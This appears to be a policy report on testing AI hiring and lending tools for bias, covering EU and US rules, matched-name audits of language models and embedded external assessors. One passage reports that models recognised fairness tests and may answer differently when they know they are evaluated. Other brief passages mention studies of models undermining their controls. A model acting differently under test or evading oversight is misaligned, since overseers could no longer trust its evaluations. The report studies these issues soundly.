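To find out whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, the provider needs to know or estimate applicants' ethnicity. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "legal conundrum" that EU law requires bias audits while restricting the data they need.

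The conflict does not affect every test. Ramadan and colleagues note that discrimination law protects more characteristics than the GDPR lists as special categories. Sex and age are not on that list, so a provider can test for gaps between men and women under the ordinary privacy rules. Testing for gaps by ethnicity, religion or most disabilities is harder because these are special category data. Applicants could give explicit consent, but an employer may struggle to show that someone who wants a job consented freely.

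The original Act tried to resolve the conflict in Article 10(5), which allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendments moved this permission to a new Article 4a and widened it to cover deployers, as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems. It is already in force, so the Dutch company can begin testing before its other duties start. The permission comes with six conditions:

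- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- the organisation limits re-use of the data and protects privacy, for example by replacing names with codes
- only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation documents their access
- no other party receives the data or gets access to them
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
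- its records explain why it needed the data

The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies urged lawmakers in January 2026 to keep such processing "strictly necessary" and clearly limited. The final text uses the phrase "strictly necessary".

The first condition should not be hard to meet, because a provider could cite the simulated audits by Zaccour and colleagues, in which synthetic data hid or understated racial gaps. The ban on access by others is a much greater obstacle to outside testing. It rules out giving a university the records with ethnicity attached, even in a secure room. It may also stop the supermarket from passing applicants' ethnicity to the Dutch company. The supermarket has both the tool's scores and the applicants' details, so it could run the test itself, but the amendments do not require it to.

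Deleting the data protects applicants if someone later breaks into the company's systems, but it also prevents anyone from repeating the test. The company would need new data to find out whether the next version of its tool has the same bias.

Neither condition has to stop the company from publishing totals. A table that counts right and wrong decisions for each ethnic group contains no individual records, and the company could add noise to the counts or merge very small groups to protect privacy. The Act could have required such a table in the database without changing the rules on sensitive data.

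Article 4a also does not cover researchers who are neither providers nor deployers. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) otherwise leaves the GDPR largely unaffected, so a university that wants to test the tool on volunteers would have to rely on the volunteers' consent or on the GDPR's provisions for research.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The amendments come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. It moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit scoring and the Act's other listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

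The postponement covers the rules on classification, data, documentation and instructions. The Omnibus did not formally postpone the article on registration, but providers seem to have nothing to register until the classification rules apply.

Tools already on the market may escape the duties for much longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system first sold before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus explains that a provider that has sold even one unit before that date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. The Dutch company could therefore launch its tool in November 2027 and keep selling it to supermarkets for years without a technical file. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but those for private employers have none.

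The size of this gap will depend on what counts as a significant change. Hiring software changes often, and retraining the model on new applicants can alter its error rates even if the code stays the same. If authorities do not treat retraining as a design change, a tool could become quite different from the one first sold yet remain exempt.

### The missing standards

The official reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities and assessment procedures they needed. A provider that follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties. Without standards, each provider has to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" means.

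The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, describes delays to the Act's harmonised standards. The Commission requested the standards from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* identifies the first as EN 18286:2026, on quality management. A quality management standard can help a company organise its testing, but a separate standard will have to specify how to measure bias.

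Outsiders also have trouble following how the standards are developed. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness in the process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters for testing because the standards may determine which groups a provider compares and how large a gap between them it can accept.

Companies had practical reasons to want a delay. A vendor that built its testing procedures in 2026 might have had to rebuild them once the standards came out, and doing the work twice would be hardest for small vendors. Banks, whose credit scoring tools also count as high-risk, welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

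But a provider can comply without a standard, because Annex IV lets it describe its own solutions where none exists. The delay also leaves applicants without the Act's protections for another 16 months and gives vendors more time to launch tools that will then be exempt. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement in November.

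The case for delay is much stronger for some duties than for others. Regulators can reasonably wait for a standard before fining a company for data that are not representative enough. But a company can describe its data, keep its test reports and register its tool without a standard. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for those duties and postponed only the rest.

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the Commission had proposed starting the duties 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards were ready, subject to final deadlines. Parliament and the Council wanted more certainty and did at least choose fixed dates instead. But if the remaining standards are still missing in late 2027, companies will have the same argument for another delay.

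### Researchers' access to platform data

The EU gives researchers much stronger rights to data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a separate 2022 law, lets approved researchers obtain data that the platforms do not publish. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination.

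Researchers apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision, and for many large platforms that country is Ireland. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must also show that they need the data and can keep it secure, and promise to publish their results free of charge.

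If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose another way to provide what the researcher needs, and the regulator decides within another 15 days. Unlike a vendor filling in a fact sheet, the platform therefore cannot refuse access just by citing a trade secret, though the secret may change the form of access.

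Researchers have been able to apply for unpublished platform data since 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. The earliest enforcement concerned a simpler right in the same article, which covers data already public on a platform, such as posts and view counts. That October, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Platforms that resist sharing public posts are unlikely to hand over internal records readily, though these cases do not show how well the procedure for unpublished data works.

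The AI Act has no equivalent for AI decision systems. The two laws overlap only where an AI system is part of a very large platform. The EU has designated LinkedIn as one, so a university team could apply for data on whether it shows the same job adverts to men and women. The team could not use Article 40 to find out how the Dutch company's tool ranks the people who apply for those jobs.

Lawmakers could extend the same procedure to high-risk systems, with a regulator vetting researchers and deciding disputes over trade secrets. They would also have to amend Article 4a. Otherwise, an approved researcher could examine a hiring tool's scores but not the ethnicity data the provider collected to test them for bias.

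## General-purpose models used for decisions

An employer or agency can automate hiring or lending decisions with a general-purpose language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, instead of software trained for those decisions. For hiring, it can tell the model to act as a recruiter, paste in a job advert and a CV, and treat the answer as a recommendation. Many vendors' products work this way.

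This spreads the information a tester needs across several companies. The model's developer knows what data it used for training, but usually doesn't know that someone is using the model to rank applicants for warehouse jobs. The vendor knows the purpose and wrote the instructions, but may know little about the training data, like many of the vendors that filled in fact sheets. The employer has the applications and hiring decisions, but may know little about the model or the instructions.

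The developer can also update or retire the model without notice, so the employer may not know that an earlier test is out of date. The same model can behave differently depending on which company hosts it and how the request reaches it. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), which proposes a way to audit models for bias, therefore recommends that audits report the exact route requests took as well as the scores.

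### A matched-name test of 14 models

Anyone with an account can send CVs to a general-purpose model, so outsiders can test it without the developer's help. The usual method comes from labour economics, where researchers send employers pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. This method doesn't require data on protected attributes or outcome labels, because the researchers choose the names and both applicants in a pair are equally qualified.

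In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this method on 14 models. They took 6,006 real US postings for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They gave the model one applicant at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

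Only the pairs with two different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, gave different answers for 1,396 pairs, choosing the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024 pairs, gives a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The table shows some of the results, where a positive number means the model favoured white names.

| Model | Released | Gap, in points |
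|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |

Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, and none significantly favoured white names. Two of those nine results are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. In a similar test by sex, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

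Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias has reversed between generations of models. The evidence about recent models is good, but the evidence about the earlier generation comes from a single model. The results also vary a lot within a generation, so an employer can't assume that a newer model is neutral.

A gap in percentage points can also mislead. If a tool advances 50% of one group and 48% of another, the impact ratio is 0.96. If it advances 5% and 3%, the gap is still 2 points, but the ratio is 0.6.

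### Newer models and disguised tests

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 12 applications each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and submitted each one under 40 names that signalled four racial groups and two sexes. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applicants four at a time.

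None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, but this difference was also not significant after correction.

To check that the test could detect bias, the researchers added some to the triage rankings. The test measured an added gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. It is therefore better at ruling out large effects than small ones.

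One model, Qwen3.5-397B, was tested in both studies. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by 1 point, while Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no gap in yes-or-no decisions when they pooled its results with those of four other models. Pooling may have hidden a gap in one model, or the studies' different applications and instructions may have changed Qwen's answers. A vendor could truthfully cite whichever result suits it.

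The test also showed how the design of an audit can affect its result:

- When the four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them as ties every time. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties say nothing about race.
- The first applicant on the list gained about 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any the researchers estimated for race in the rankings.
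- Rewording the instructions seemed to turn the models against Black applicants by 0.32 rating points. The effect almost vanished once the researchers noticed that the Black names had been on weaker applications in that part of the test.

The models also recognised obvious tests. When asked the purpose of a request with four identical applications, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The figure fell to 2% when the researchers varied the applicants' qualifications to disguise the test. A model that recognises a fairness test may answer more carefully than it would for a real employer. Safety tests are less reliable for the same reason. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation.

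### What name swaps miss

Real applicants differ in more than their names. Suppose a tool rejects everyone with a career break of more than a year and advances everyone else. Changing the name on a CV makes no difference, so a matched test finds no bias. But if 30% of women and 10% of men have had such a break, the tool advances 70% of women and 90% of men, an impact ratio of 0.78. New York City's hiring audits would detect this gap, but they can't show whether the name itself affects the decision, so a tester needs both kinds of evidence.

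In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tried to combine them. They built 60,800 CVs from population statistics, so that education and experience vary between groups roughly as they do in reality. They then separated the part of each gap between groups that came through job-relevant qualifications from the part that came through stand-ins for the applicant's group. They found patterns of discrimination that the overall gaps had hidden.

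Names are also only one sign of an applicant's demographic group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, who ran 14.8 million prompts and found that the size and direction of models' apparent bias depended on which sign of a group the tester used.

Adding more signs of sex or race to a CV makes it more realistic but makes the result harder to interpret. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. The male and female versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptive wording, such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women. Five models, most of them fairly old, estimated a salary for each version. Every model's estimates were on average 1% to 2.8% higher for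 men, whether it was asked to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert.

A follow-up test on 300 CVs used the same descriptive wording for both sexes. The name, title and pronouns alone still had a detectable effect in four of eight cases, where they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. The rest came from wording the researchers had added. Real CVs may contain such wording, but this experiment can't show how often. Its results don't contradict the advantage for women that Gao and colleagues found in newer models, because a tool could favour women for interviews and still suggest lower pay for them.

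Real instructions also differ from test instructions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found little bias when simple prompts told models not to discriminate. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female applicants.

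Removing names did not solve the problem, because models also responded to membership of a college alumni network, which can suggest an applicant's race. To learn how its tool behaves, an employer therefore has to test its own instructions on CVs like the ones it receives. Outsiders can rarely do this, because vendors seldom publish their instructions.

### What developers and users could disclose

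*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes disclosures to fill some of these gaps. It divides the duties between companies that supply general-purpose models and companies that use them in products.

Suppliers would disclose which companies use their models and for what purposes. If a hiring tool discriminates, an investigator could find out which model it runs on and check whether other tools built on that model have the same problem. Suppliers would also study how their training decisions affect fairness or, if they can't afford to, disclose enough for others to do so.

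Knowing who uses a model matters because employers that use the same one can all make the same mistake about an applicant. Suppose a qualified applicant has a 30% chance of rejection at each of five companies. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all five reject the applicant is about 0.2%. If all five rely on the same model and it always gives the applicant the same result, the chance is 30%.

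Companies that use the models would disclose three things:

- which social groups their users belong to, so that testers can see whom the system serves badly
- how the system personalises its answers, including how much of a user's history it stores
- what people use the system for, and whether the company has modified the model

The proposal about social groups suits a chatbot better than a hiring tool. Recruiters use the hiring tool, but the people it may harm are the applicants. A tester would need to know the applicants' race and sex, which often only the employer could collect.

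Collecting this information also carries risks. Noncitizens and gay or transgender people may have good reason not to reveal their identities, and a government could use the records for surveillance. Raman and colleagues suggest collecting only the attributes a test needs, storing them separately, and giving access only to auditors and public agencies. They also suggest publishing a general description of personalisation and disclosing the details of each user's data only to that user.

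The practical objections are also serious. US federal agencies have struggled to list their own uses of AI, and private companies have many more, some covered by confidential contracts. The paperwork would be hardest for small companies, and this could strengthen the largest developers. Raman and colleagues therefore favour starting with high-risk uses or voluntary standards. A list limited to hiring, lending and similar decisions would be much shorter and still support most of the testing described here.

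They do not ask developers to disclose their pretraining data, partly because it is often a trade secret and partly because nobody yet knows how to predict a tool's fairness from it. That is reasonable for a test of hiring decisions, because a tester would learn much less from a list of billions of web pages than from a few thousand of the tool's decisions.

### Is black-box access enough?

All the name tests described above could work with black-box access, but Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more. A language model can receive a practically unlimited number of inputs, so a tester has to guess which ones will reveal a problem. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault. Asking a model to explain an answer doesn't help much, because the explanation may not match how the model reached it.

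An auditor with access to a model's internals can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, instead of trying changes at random. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove come back. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by echoing their politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than any set of sample answers.

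The experiment by Karvonen and Marks supports their argument. The models justified biased decisions in neutral-sounding terms, so reading their written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks then located patterns of internal activity linked to race and sex and neutralised them, which cut every gap to below 2.5 percentage points. GPT-4o customers can't do this because they don't have access to the model's internal activity. Marks works at Anthropic, so the study is not fully external, but other researchers can repeat this part of the work on models with public weights.

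Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum for an audit. They point out that relying on it lets regulators apply one standard procedure to many systems, but they leave open which audits need stronger access.

Another objection is that more access makes leaks more likely. A stolen model could harm the developer's business and the public. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could test the model through a controlled connection without receiving a copy, or work in a secure room at the developer's office under confidentiality agreements. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites.

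As with simpler systems, black-box access can be enough to find out whether a tool selects fewer women, but not to explain why. Testers have another reason to need deeper access to language models, because a model might detect the test and change its answers.

### What present rules require

The EU AI Act has rules for general-purpose models that are separate from its high-risk duties for hiring tools built on them. Under Article 53, a developer must publish a summary of the content it used for training. It must also give technical documentation to companies that build on the model and, on request, to the authorities. The authorities' version covers methods for detecting bias in the data where applicable. Outside testers get only the public summary. It can suggest that a language or country is poorly represented, but it can't show how the model treats job applicants. Raman and colleagues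 note that the EU's code of practice for these models prioritizes serious incidents over the wider effects of biased outputs.

US state laws on the largest developers mostly concern severe safety risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses on catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Unfair rejection of women by a model would not meet that definition, regardless of how many women it affected.

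The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes similar laws in New York and Illinois that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it excludes a small vendor that sells a hiring tool built on a rented model. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

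California's newest laws could apply more widely. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that SB 813, signed in September, creates a framework for independent organisations that check AI systems and models. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency. Both laws could help auditors of hiring tools, but as StateScoop describes them, neither gives auditors a right to data.

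| Rule | Covers discrimination in decisions? | Gives outside testers data? |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general models | Only indirectly, through documentation | A public summary of training content |
| California SB 53 | No, severe safety risks | Safety frameworks, but no decision records |
| New York RAISE Act | No, severe safety risks | Safety frameworks, but no decision records |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, mainly severe safety risks | No decision records; developers' auditors examine compliance from 2028 |
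| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Possibly, depending on the audit | No new right to data |

New York City's hiring audits suffered from loose definitions and from auditors who relied on their clients for data, so better rules for auditors are useful. But a register of auditors doesn't determine what they should measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

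### Assessors inside the companies

Two developers have recently given selected outsiders much deeper access than any of these laws gives independent researchers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, would get "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and office space.

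IT之家's Chinese news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) adds that their access to internal tools roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff. By that standard METR is an external tester, although Anthropic chose it.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require it to remove certain kinds of information, and it did so within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

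METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but can't judge it for themselves. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, which makes its absence more serious.

METR conducted an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), under weaker terms. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and the company could have blocked publication. Anthropic made no redactions, perhaps because the reviewers had seen far less confidential material. The rules on what assessors may publish therefore matter more as they gain access.

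OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the assessors working securely on OpenAI's premises within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot's access was much more restricted than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

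The assessors have published some of the terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

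These risks give evaluators a strong reason to work inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release is too late, because the model can cause harm while the developer is using it internally. Outsiders also can't tell from a model's answers whether the company monitors it properly.

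Even with access, a result can be hard to check. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, also stressed expertise and repeatable tests. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. But those examiners have legal powers and the bank doesn't choose them, while METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it assesses.

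METR, Apollo and Transluce have announced work on dangerous model behaviour and the pace of AI research, not on discrimination in hiring or lending. A developer could use the same secure offices for fairness tests, but its assessors would see only part of the evidence. The developer may have logs of the CVs an employer sent and the model's answers, but the employer knows whom it interviewed and hired, so a full test would also need the employer's cooperation.
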